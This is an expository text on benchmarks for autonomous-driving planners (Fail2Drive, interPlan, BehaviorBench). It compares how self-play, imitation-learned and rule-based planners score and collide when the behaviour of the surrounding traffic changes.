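In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did so in one Fail2Drive scenario, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. They had apparently learned to give way to emergency vehicles instead of responding to how a vehicle moves.

An earlier benchmark, interPlan, varied the behaviour of surrounding traffic more broadly. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) altered nuPlan recordings to create 80 scenarios with roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and lane changes. In the lane changes, conservative drivers braked as soon as the ego vehicle entered their lane, while assertive ones reacted only once it had fully merged. PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and 42 on interPlan, where five learned planners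 scored between 4 and 25.

These low scores are only weak evidence about how planners respond to other drivers. Fifty of the 80 scenarios mainly test obstacles and pedestrians, and only nine test the assertive drivers alone. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it never reached the target lane, regardless of how the drivers there behaved. It still scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

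*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effect of other drivers. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, takes 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo recordings and runs each one with eight kinds of traffic behaviour, keeping everything else the same. A drive scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane.

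The main subject is a planner trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one planner control all the cars. SMART learned by imitating human driving in Waymo's recordings. The table gives scores with five of the eight kinds of traffic.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Aggressive | IDM | Cautious | Replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
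| SMART | 33.3 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play planner overfits to the drivers it trained with, but the scores alone do not establish this. The planner keeps 78% of its score when IDM vehicles replace the copies of itself in the surrounding traffic. PDM-Closed and the IDM planner did not learn from self-play traffic, yet their scores also fall, to 83% and 73% of their original values. Self-play traffic therefore seems to be easier for all the planners. Cautious traffic is harder for all four, possibly because hesitant cars block the way.

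Collision rates are stronger evidence. The self-play planner caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM vehicles. That higher rate did not fall steadily as training continued to 100 billion steps, so more practice with the same kind of driver evidently did not prepare the planner for another kind. The gap was even wider with a more detailed reward.

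SMART also seems to benefit from familiar traffic. It got its highest score when the surrounding cars replayed recordings of human drivers, while the self-play and IDM planners got their lowest scores in that traffic. Replayed cars cannot react to the planner, so they suit one that stays close to the path of the human driver it replaced, to whom those cars originally reacted.

Varying the drivers during training may help planners generalise. Distelzweig and colleagues point to GigaFlow, a self-play system that gives each car different priorities, such as comfort or speed. It has produced robust planners after 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it cannot test how planners respond to drivers who ignore them.
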